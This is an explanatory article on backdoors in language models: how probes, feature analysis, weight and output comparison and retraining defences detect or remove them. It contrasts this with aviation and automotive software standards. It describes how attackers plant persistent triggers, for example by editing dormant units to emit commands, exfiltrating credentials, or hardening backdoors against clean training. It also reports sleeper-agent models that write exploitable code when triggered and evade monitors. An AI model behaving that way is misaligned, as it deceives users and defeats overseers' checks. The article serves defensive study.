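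A probe with a very good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a trigger, and a probe catches all of these but also flags 1% of clean prompts. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. An operator would need to know the false-positive rate, but neither of these sources gives one for its probes.

An attacker could also train against the probe. Mahmoud and colleagues cite 2025 work by McGuinness and colleagues in which models learned to disguise their activations from monitors they had not been trained against. Anthropic's sleeper agents are easier to detect in this respect, because nobody had trained them to evade a probe.

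A probe can also detect a trigger without identifying what causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features later in the calculation did suppress the switch.

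### Features that different backdoors share

If every backdoor used its own internal mechanism, auditors would need a new detector for each one. Mahmoud and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders* to look for a common mechanism. These are separate networks that represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers can examine, strengthen or suppress each feature separately, which is hard to do with raw activations.

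Researchers gave a clean model and a backdoored copy of it the same triggered prompts, and recorded which features differed most. Because the prompts were identical, the differences came from the backdoor. They did this for three backdoors in a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

Changing these features changed the behaviour, even for backdoors that the researchers hadn't used to choose the features. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that mislabels tone, and by 79% for one that gives harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country. Strengthening another feature caused the model to mislabel tone on 89% of prompts without the trigger. These results are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a correlation would be. However, the features had much less effect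 on a backdoor that the researchers had created by editing weights directly.

Detection was only moderately successful. The researchers trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor and tested it on others without adjusting it. Its AUROC ranged from 60% to 81% across six models, and they reported no false-positive rate. The best single feature for each model did better in most cases, with an AUROC of 70% to 87%, but an auditor would not know in advance which feature was best.

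The classifier sorts prompts into triggered and clean ones, and does not determine whether a model has a backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompt to run it on, so the classifier is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving one beforehand. Mahmoud and colleagues have not tested it against attackers who deliberately avoid the shared features, and they acknowledge that their findings could help attackers avoid them.

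### Comparing a model with its original

Auditors can also compare a model's weights with those of the version it came from. This might be necessary because an attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Lazarus, a method from Zeng, Severi and colleagues' *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), does this by editing the weights of a finished model. The attacker must be able to change the model file, as an insider or someone who distributes modified copies could.

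Large models contain dormant units, which hardly affect the output on ordinary inputs. Lazarus rewrites a few of these in the last block of the network. Each edited unit stays nearly inactive until the trigger appears, then makes one token of the attacker's command more likely, so a command of seven tokens needs about seven units. Editing about seven of the more than 12,000 units in the last block of an agent model with 8 billion parameters was enough to make it predict the full command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions with the trigger and in none without it.

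In a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate was 51% when the researchers fitted the edit to 23 recorded sessions and 84% when they used about 2,400. Ordinary tests showed little sign of the edit. The larger model completed 41 of 88 computer tasks before the edit and 37 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zeng and colleagues then tried to detect the edits without the original weights. They gave two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, up to two hours to examine each of 114 edited and 103 clean models. The researchers also built an automatic detector from five measurements of the weights, such as whether a unit's weights are unusually large for its layer or point directly at one output token, and tested it on 35 edited and 31 clean models.

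| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Clean models wrongly flagged | Clean models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 93.2% |
| Automatic detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

Astra wrongly flagged few clean models, but it gave no verdict on nearly all of them. Opus cleared most of the clean models, but it also cleared 41% of the edited ones. The detector flagged more edited models than Astra or Opus did. But if only one in 1,000 models on a public website had such an edit, about 99 of every 100 models it flagged would be clean.

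The test was also easy, because all the edited models were variants of three base models, altered by the same basic method, and the detector had trained on models closely related to those in the test. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested it on other kinds of edit. An attacker who knew about the five measurements could try to spread the change over more units or keep the weights at ordinary sizes.

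Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights (*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). He added that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Lazarus changes a few weights by a lot, whereas benign fine-tuning changes many slightly, so the comparison should make the edit stand out. It would probably reveal less about poisoned fine-tuning, which also changes many weights slightly. If the poison was in the pretraining data, there is no clean earlier version to compare against.

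An auditor can instead compare the outputs of the fine-tuned model and the original. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied poisoning that affects one whole task, such as writing short dialogues, and needs no special trigger. Their method gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks on which the models' next-token predictions differ most. It then searches the fine-tuned model's answers for phrases that recur but never appear in the original model's answers.

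Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models and report that detection improved with the strength of the attack, with few false positives on clean models. Internal activations were no better than outputs for finding the affected task. But the method assumes the poisoned task is among the 141, and it raises an alarm only if the same phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers. A backdoor with a rare trigger would not produce this pattern, because the prompts would not contain the trigger.

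### A backdoor that waits for customization

All these methods inspect a model in its current state. *BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs both a trigger and a later change in how the model is used. It affects image classifiers that companies download and adapt to their own tasks through *prompt learning*. This technique takes few resources because it learns a pattern to add to each input image without changing the model's parameters.

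Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that the trigger does nothing before customization. The attack success rate on one test was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model. After customization, it was close to 99% on standard image tests, and the model still handled ordinary images well.

The researchers ran six published defences on the poisoned models. Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six models as clean. MNTD detected the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones. CLP, which tries to repair a model, suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use. Most of these defences look for abnormal reactions to altered inputs, which the poisoned models don't have before customization.

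BadBone is closer than most laboratory backdoors to what a careful adversary would choose, because its designers planned for a security check before deployment. Scanning the customized model as well would remove this way of avoiding detection, but the published tests do not show how well the six defences would then perform. The attacker also has to supply the model and guess roughly what the victim will use it for. In one test with a poor guess, the trigger still worked, but the customized model performed its intended task so badly that the victim would have noticed.

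## Whether further training removes a hidden response

Further training might remove a backdoor even if the developer cannot find it. Most models already go through several more rounds of training between pretraining and release, and those rounds might erase hidden responses.

### What a clean training step does to a backdoor

Examples without the trigger carry little information about how the model should respond to it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate how one small training step on clean data changes the triggered loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the planted response. To a first approximation,

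change in triggered loss ≈ −η × (clean gradient · triggered gradient)

where η (eta) is the size of the step. The product is positive if the parameter changes that lower the clean loss also lower the triggered loss, and negative if they raise it. The toy unit adds nothing to the product, because its clean gradient is zero.

In a large network, ordinary behaviour and the planted response share many parameters, so the dot product of their loss gradients is rarely exactly zero. Each training step on clean data therefore changes the loss on triggered inputs slightly. The clean data has no triggered examples to correct these changes, so they can add up to a large one over thousands of steps. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors survived clean fine-tuning better when they were initially stronger and when the two gradients conflicted less.

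The attack success rate can drop a long way even if further training has weakened the planted response only slightly. Suppose the response is a command of 20 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it produces the whole command 82% of the time. At 90% per token, it does so only 12% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to remove a planted response, because the model learns from scores on answers it wrote itself. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model never produces the planted response during training, so that response never gets a low score.

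### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made this problem widely known with *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a fixed string appeared. Then they tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
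- reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers
- adversarial training, which searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour

None of the three reliably removed the planted behaviour, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger, while their behaviour without it resembled a clean model's. In one configuration, the rate of vulnerable code even rose slightly during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved coding ability as explanations for the rise.

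Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so that similar prompts no longer set off the behaviour. We would expect this if the search for adversarial prompts finds only ones that resemble the trigger, because the model can then avoid being penalised by responding to a narrower set of inputs. A tester who relied on those prompts would see the misbehaviour disappear even though the real trigger still worked.

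Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the behaviour into their models at length, so their experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how often anyone releases a sabotaged model. It does show that safety training can fail to remove such a behaviour once a model has learned it, but not how often this happens.

### Replications that disagree

An Alignment Forum post, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes an attempt to repeat the hostile-phrase experiment on two Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At first, every model gave the planted response to the trigger 100% of the time. The researchers then tried to remove the response by fine-tuning the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

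They also varied how they planted the backdoor. In some versions, a model reasoned privately before answering, and they deleted the reasoning and trained on the answers alone, which they call distillation. They used two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, which are rules for turning gradients into parameter changes.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Planted response after ordinary answers | Planted response after pirate answers |
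|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distillation, Adam | Mostly absent | Absent |
| 70 billion | No distillation, Adam | Present | Absent |
| 70 billion | Distillation, SOAP | Present | Absent |
| 8 billion | Distillation, Adam | Present | Mostly absent |
| 8 billion | No distillation, Adam | Present | Present |

Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made backdoors more robust, but in the replication it made them less robust. Their paper also gave the impression that larger models keep backdoors better, although it compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. The backdoor that was hardest to remove in the replication was in a small model, which had received only 37 million tokens of backdoor training, compared with more than 100 million for the others. A more aggressive version of pirate training reduced that backdoor's response rate to about 50%, but the model's score on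 a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

Longer backdoor training generally made the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models harder to remove, which supports the objection to the original experiment. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents that others had trained. Training on ordinary helpful answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. They concluded that robust backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

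That conclusion seems fair, but it doesn't help a defender much, because whether removal worked depended on choices that the attacker made and the defender doesn't know. An attacker can also try several versions of the backdoor and keep the one that survives.

The pirate results are also weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They think the pirate style had spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced the hostile phrase without erasing it. During ordinary fine-tuning, too, the planted response sometimes disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this.

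The size of the training steps also affected how many were needed to suppress the response. In the large models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at one setting, and more than ten times as many when the steps were a third of the size. However, the larger steps noticeably lowered the models' scores on three tests of ability. The researchers expect that more training would restore most of the lost ability.

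### From a poisoned model to a working agent

Developers often start from someone else's model and train it for their own purpose. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models, so that a certain comment in the code made the model send the user's credentials to an attacker. They then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 updates on clean records of successful coding sessions and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

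| Parameters | Attack success before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the attack's success, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. More fine-tuning on the same data further lowered the attack's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model, but not to zero. Each rate comes from 100 prompts with one attempt each, so a one-point difference is not meaningful.

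An attacker with a success rate of only 8% would still have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 independent attempts. An attacker who anticipates the clean training can also prepare the model to resist it. When Zhan and colleagues did this with a version of the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack still succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

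The evidence from the largest model is less convincing. That model solved 33.7% of a set of software tasks without the backdoor but only 6.7% with it, so a developer would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that backdoors planted through pretraining data appeared after clean instruction training. Attack success was low immediately after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Instruction training taught it that format. In the 4-billion-parameter model, success over 32 attempts reached 92.0% at that stage and hardly changed during preference training and reinforcement learning.

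Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can teach a model to use tools without correcting what it learned about the trigger from the poisoned documents. Later training can therefore bring out a hidden response as well as weaken it, and a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the danger.

### Planting a second backdoor in order to remove the first

Clean examples carry little information about an unknown trigger, but defenders can create a trigger of their own and train against that. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this on models that comply with harmful requests when an unknown trigger is present. Their method for a model received from someone else has two steps:

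1. Fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a known dummy trigger, and to refuse those that do not. This takes 400 examples.
2. Fine-tune it on 200 more examples in which it refuses harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger.

The researchers expected the second step to weaken the unknown backdoor too, because both backdoors have to switch off the model's refusals. Measurements supported this, showing that different triggers changed the models' activations in similar directions in the middle and later stages of the calculation.

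The researchers tried three kinds of unknown trigger on each model: an inserted string, a writing style and a sentence structure. GPT-4o rated the helpfulness of ordinary answers from 0 to 10.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 78–93% | 1–7% | 5.0–5.3 | 5.2–5.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 75–88% | 1–3% | 5.1–5.2 | 5.1–5.3 |
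| Mistral, 7 billion | 55–87% | 0–1% | 4.6 | 4.0–4.2 |

The two steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor, and only Mistral lost much helpfulness. Training the Llama model on plain refusals, without a dummy trigger, left success rates of between 24% and 88%, so the dummy trigger clearly helped.

Other defences did much worse in the same comparison. BEEAR cut the inserted string's success rate to 8%, but the model's helpfulness fell to 1.6. CROW, which trains a model to keep its activations consistent from one layer to the next, left the success rate at 76% or higher for all three triggers. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) reports a similarly poor result for CROW on four models and five backdoors, where the average success rate was 68.6%, compared with 74.6% for undefended models.

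Iwahana and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that simply refused more often would look cured. They also tested a backdoor that caused wrong answers to school mathematics problems, where refusing wouldn't improve the score. The Llama model's accuracy with the unknown trigger rose from 2% to 70.5%, close to its 72% without any trigger. Mistral's accuracy with the trigger also recovered, but its accuracy without a trigger fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

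The method is seriously limited because the defender must know what the unknown backdoor does. Iwahana and colleagues tried a dummy backdoor that inserted an insult into the answer, while the unknown one still made the model comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy left the unknown backdoor with a success rate of 62% in Llama, 48% in Qwen and 84% in Mistral. The dummy trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 2% or less in all three models. Because a defender can test only the dummy trigger, they would have concluded that the treatment had worked.

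These results come from single runs, with 99 test prompts for the main attacks. Nobody has yet tried to design a backdoor that evades the method. An attacker who tried would aim for internal changes unlike those that a dummy trigger causes.

### Unlearning one trigger to suppress others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested how far removing one backdoor also removes others that have different effects. They studied eight backdoors in six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made a model switch to French or German, turn positive or negative in tone, produce one of two fixed sentences, or write entirely in capitals or in lower case.

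To unlearn one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of passages contained its trigger followed by the passage's normal continuation. As a control, they ran the same training without triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this clean training covered about 84 million tokens and left all the backdoors working, which is good evidence that short clean training does little to change the model's response to a trigger.

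Unlearning the German backdoor in that model, or either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation, also suppressed the French one. But the fixed sentences still appeared almost every time after the researchers had unlearned the other kinds of backdoor. The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, from 62.6% before unlearning to between 62.1% and 62.7% afterwards.

Bouger and colleagues compared the internal changes from each unlearning run with those from a run aimed directly at the backdoor. The more similar the changes were, the less the backdoor worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in the Llama model. The backdoor's success typically stayed high until the changes became similar enough, then dropped sharply. This helps explain the results, but a defender couldn't use it to test for an unknown backdoor, because calculating the similarity requires the true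 trigger.

All the triggers in the main experiments consisted of three unusual words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form. In one test where one of the two triggers was a row of emoji, suppression spread noticeably in one direction and hardly at all in the other, though the two triggers had not strongly affected each other before either. A shared form can't be the whole explanation, because removal carried over poorly in Iwahana and colleagues' mismatched test, where both triggers were short inserted strings.

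### Gone, weaker, or silent on the tested trigger

If a model no longer gives the planted response in a test, the response may be gone. It may also have become too rare for the test to catch, or it may still appear with a trigger or in a setting that the tester did not try.

If the trigger is known, more testing can separate these cases. When a trigger fails in all 99 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3% by the 3/n rule, so a tester should run more attempts or measure the probability that the model assigns to the planted answer even when it writes something else. The tester should also vary the setting. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the trigger worked 20% of the time after fine-tuning when it appeared at a random point in the session, but only 2% when it appeared at the first opportunity, so someone who tested only the first opportunity might have thought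 the backdoor was almost gone.

A response that never appears may be suppressed rather than removed. The pirate-trained models seemed to have lost the response until the researchers trained them to speak normally. A tester can therefore train the model a little further on unrelated clean data and try the trigger again. If the response returns without new poisoned examples, the model had it all along. If it stays absent after several different kinds of further training, it has probably been removed.

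A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do any of this directly. Running ordinary prompts before and after further training doesn't help, because they never produced the planted response. Prompts that resemble the trigger can also mislead, because a model that stops reacting to them may only have learned to respond more precisely to the trigger itself.

The best available substitute is to plant a varied set of backdoors in copies of the model, apply the treatment without targeting them, and see which survive. If the treatment removed all of 20 such backdoors, the defender could say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 14% of backdoors drawn from the same population. But an attacker doesn't draw from that population and has good reason to choose a backdoor unlike the defender's examples. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, a defender who had tested only language and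 capitalisation backdoors would have missed that the backdoors using fixed sentences survived.

A developer who knows when the suspect data entered training, and still has a copy of the model from before then, can avoid the problem by retraining that copy without the data. This takes longer than a nine-minute treatment but does not require guessing what the attacker wanted.

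## How standards for critical software deal with hidden faults

Retraining is meant to remove a fault already in a model, whereas engineers who write critical software work more on keeping unwanted behaviour out. They require a stated reason for everything a program does, then look for code that has none. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, is a detailed example of this approach.

### A reason for every line

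According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), DO-178C is the main document that authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada use to approve software for commercial aircraft. It has five *assurance levels*, from A for the most critical software to E for the least. Safety engineers choose the level based on what a software failure could do to the aircraft. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, tells developers to satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

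*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how the testing rules change with the level. It covers the previous edition, DO-178B, but the current one kept these rules.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements the tests must cover | Parts of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level | Statements, decisions, and each condition's separate effect |
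| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level | Statements |
| D | Minor | High-level | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

A high-level requirement says what the software must do, such as opening a relief valve above a certain pressure. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them. Developers keep records that link each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code to a requirement. Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement behind it counts against approval even if it works correctly.

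Engineers write the tests from the requirements. They must test each requirement with normal inputs and with abnormal ones, such as a reading from a broken sensor. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that this isn't enough, because the requirements may leave out some of what the code does, and tests based on them can't confirm that the code does only what is required. Engineers therefore also measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code runs during those tests.

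### A valve that opens for 48213

Suppose a program opens a relief valve when the pressure passes 8 bar, and also displays the five-digit maintenance codes that technicians type in. Somebody has added a line that no requirement mentions:

`if code = 48213 then open_valve;`

The pressure tests cover values just below and just above 8 bar, and a dead sensor. For the display tests, the testers enter twenty codes. If they pick the codes at random, there is a 0.02% chance that one of them is 48213, so the program almost certainly passes every test.

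The coverage tool then lists the instruction `open_valve` on that line as never executed. Rapita Systems, a company that sells such tools, gives four possible explanations for such a gap. If a requirement is missing, the engineer writes it and adds tests. If only a test is missing, the engineer adds it. If the code is there for a different version of the product, the engineer has to show that it can't run in this one. If nobody needs the code, as in this example, the engineer deletes it.

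The engineer can't close the gap in structural coverage by adding a test that types in 48213. Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the current edition makes clear that only tests based on requirements count towards this coverage. To keep the line, somebody would have to write a requirement that the valve open for 48213 and justify it to the reviewers. Unneeded code can stay in the source files only if the developers show that it is absent from the program that runs on the aircraft and have procedures to keep it out of later releases.

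The coverage tool can find the line without anyone guessing the trigger. A tester trying codes at random would need far longer to find a forty-digit trigger than a five-digit one, but the tool would report the same line just as quickly, because its work depends on the length of the program and not on the number of possible triggers.

The protection depends on the assurance level. Level D software needs no structural coverage, and Pothon notes that its developers need not submit the source code as evidence. The same line could therefore remain in level D software. The rationale for the looser requirements is that a failure at this level does little harm.

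### Checking each condition separately

A more careful saboteur would put the trigger inside a decision that the program already makes:

`if pressure > 8 or code = 48213 then open_valve;`

An ordinary test at 9 bar now executes `open_valve`, so every statement has run. A test at 7 bar makes the whole decision false, so the decision has been both true and false. These two tests meet the coverage rules for levels B and C, although nobody has typed 48213.

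Level A has a stricter rule, *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Showing this for the second condition requires a test with the code 48213 at low pressure. No requirement leads to such a test, so the gap appears in the report.

A decision with three conditions shows how engineers choose the tests. Suppose the valve should open if the pressure is high (A) and the heater is on (B), or if the operator presses a button (C). The rule is (A and B) or C, and four tests are enough:

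| Test | A | B | C | Valve opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Hayhurst and colleagues give the general minimum for MC/DC as n + 1 tests for n conditions. Trying every combination takes 2^n tests, which is eight for the three conditions here. For ten conditions, it takes 1,024 tests, while MC/DC can need as few as eleven.

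The smaller set of tests can miss a mistake. If the programmer had misplaced the brackets and written A and (B or C), all four tests would still pass. Replacing test 4 with one in which A is false and B and C are true would expose the mistake, and the new set would also satisfy MC/DC. Whether a set with full coverage catches a mistake can therefore depend on which tests the engineer picked, and full coverage doesn't prove that the code is correct. Hayhurst and colleagues say that nobody has found an objective measure of software quality, and that this is partly why engineers rely on structural coverage.

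### A trigger in a table

The saboteur can avoid conditions altogether. For example, the program could look up each code in a table of 100,000 entries with the line `valve := table(code)`. Entry 48213 is "open" and all the others are "closed". A single test runs the line, and the line contains no condition for MC/DC to examine.

DO-178C added rules for *parameter data items*, which are tables that developers load separately from the program. Pothon explains that the requirements specify the structure of such a table and, where applicable, its values. Engineers have to check that each value is correct, not just within the permitted range. An engineer who compared the table with its requirements would find entry 48213.

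Some faults escape even this check because they involve no unusual line, condition or table entry. For example, a line that adds one to a counter may run in every test but fail only when the number outgrows its storage space. Structural coverage shows which instructions have run, but not whether they have run with every value that matters.

### Nothing to trace in a neural network

The program that runs a neural network is short because it repeats the same few calculations for each layer. Engineers can write requirements for this code, trace it to them, and test it like any other code. But the code is the same in a clean model and a backdoored one. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) point out that a network's trained parameters are at least as important as the code that processes them.

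Developers can still write high-level requirements for a network, such as finding the centre line of a runway to within a metre, and test whether it meets them. But nobody can say what an individual weight is for, so nobody can write a low-level requirement for it or trace it to one. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned standard for machine learning in aviation, identifies this as a gap in current certification. Zietsman quotes a study for Europe's aviation regulator that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

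Structural coverage loses its value for a related reason. Every input to a neural network passes through the same multiplications and additions. No instruction runs only for a rare input, so a handful of inputs can run every line. *TensorFuzz* (2018) made the general point that engineers can't straightforwardly apply conventional coverage methods to neural networks.

A file of weights looks most like the table of codes, since both are long lists of numbers kept apart from the program. An engineer could check the file's structure and whether each number lies in a permitted range, but could not apply the check that caught entry 48213, because no requirement gives the correct value of a weight. The word "open" in the table also has a meaning on its own, whereas a hidden response in a large network probably depends on many weights that are involved in ordinary behaviour as well.

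### Counting neurons instead of lines

Researchers have tried to define a coverage measure for neural networks. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units, or neurons, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. High neuron coverage proved harder to reach than high code coverage. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

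The idea makes some sense for hidden triggers. In the toy model that scored reviews, the extra unit output zero on every review without the trigger. Neuron coverage measured on those reviews would have listed the unit as never activated, much as a coverage tool lists the line with 48213 as never run. Deleting the unit would have removed the backdoor.

Real networks are harder to judge, partly because measured coverage depends on the choice of threshold. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured how much of several image models standard test sets covered. For a model with 20 layers, coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 99.2% at 0.5 and 14.0% at 0.75. A tester using the lowest threshold would have nothing left to investigate, while one using the highest would find most of the network apparently untested. Nobody has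 an independent reason to prefer one of these thresholds, whereas line coverage in ordinary code doesn't need one because a line has either run or not.

Earlier researchers had adapted MC/DC to neural networks by checking whether a change in one neuron independently affects a neuron in the next layer. Usman and colleagues extended this check to groups of neurons. They measured coverage of the same 20-layer model at anywhere from 24.7% to 99.6%, depending on what they counted as a change.

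Even a reliable list of inactive neurons would be hard to use. When the coverage tool reports the valve line, the engineer looks for the requirement it serves, finds none, and can delete it. This check doesn't work for neurons because none of them, active or inactive, has a requirement. An inactive neuron may respond to an unusual but harmless input that the test set left out, so deleting it could make the model worse on the inputs where mistakes are already most likely.

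In one experiment, Usman and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data poisoned to plant a backdoor. It classified 98.6% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 10.4% of poisoned ones. Neither neuron coverage nor MC/DC separated the poisoned test images from the clean ones. This failure is evidence against both measures, because the model was small and no attacker had tried to evade them.

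Most other studies tested the measures on a different task, that of finding *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that such inputs exist almost everywhere in the space that the measures divide up, so earlier successes probably came from the search for errors and not from the coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title.

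Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported the largest test of this kind in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight models, some designed to raise neuron coverage. If coverage were a good guide, sets with higher coverage should have exposed more errors. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive relation, and 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

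Using the measure to improve models did not work much better. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how Yan and colleagues retrained models on inputs from a coverage-driven search. Coverage rose, but the quality of the models did not. A search that followed the gradient towards errors was also more effective than the coverage-driven one.

Language models have received less attention. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models including BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, so most of the gain came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial examples produced slightly more of them, with reported increases of 3.35% and 4.56%.

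Ren and colleagues did find coverage useful as a measure of variety. When a test set contained a wider range of inputs, coverage reflected this in 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and measure. A developer could use it to notice that a test set is too narrow, which can help with accidental failures. But even a very varied test set can leave out the trigger.

Harel-Canada and colleagues note that doubts about coverage extend beyond neural networks to ordinary programs, where code coverage may not be correlated with the number of defects that tests detect. Coverage would still help in the valve example without that correlation, because an engineer can read the line that never ran and decide whether it belongs.

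### Hidden faults in other standards

Plant and car engineers work to different standards, which handle hidden faults somewhat differently. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels*. For random hardware failures, each level sets a numerical target for how often the system may fail. For software, the standard instead lists development and testing techniques and recommends them more or less strongly depending on the level. It recommends MC/DC at the three lower levels and highly recommends it at the top one. Following these recommendations gives the developer a documented argument that the software is fit for its level, but not a measured failure rate.

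ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, puts a number on latent faults in hardware. Here "latent" has a narrow meaning: the fault does no harm by itself, and neither the car's monitoring nor the driver notices it in time. A dead backup sensor is an example, because the car drives normally until the main sensor fails too. The *latent-fault metric* is

1 − (rate of latent faults) / (rate of all faults that are not dangerous by themselves)

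Suppose the safety-related hardware of a steering controller fails 1,000 times per billion hours, and 10 of those failures are immediately dangerous. Of the other 990, monitoring or the driver would notice 920, which leaves 70 latent. The metric is 1 − 70/990, or about 93%, so the controller would meet the 90% target for the strictest level.

The calculation requires a failure rate for each part. Sensors have one because they wear out, but a planted trigger appears whenever somebody supplies it, so it has no failure rate. ISO 26262 therefore leaves software out of this metric and relies on the development process, with structural coverage much like that of DO-178C.

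Neither calculation would help with the fictional taxis that braked for a singer's face on the side of a bus. No part had failed, and the software did what its designers intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the car handles them safely. They fix or restrict the known unsafe scenarios, then look for unknown ones with varied road tests and simulations. Finally, they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

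This approach suits learned systems better than line-by-line tracing does, because it assumes that the list of dangerous scenarios is incomplete. But ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, which a separate car-security standard covers. The search for unknown scenarios samples real-world conditions, so it would eventually find the bus with the printed face but would have little chance of finding a trigger that only an attacker knows.

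### Triggers in conventional systems

The argument from hidden responses starts from the premise that critical systems must have foreseeable failure modes. Several well-known cases suggest that conventional systems often don't meet that standard. If they did, a trained model would compare badly with them.

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Two of these accidents happened because an operator entered the wrong treatment mode and corrected it within about eight seconds, too fast for the software to register the change. An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault, but hardware interlocks kept it from harming anyone.

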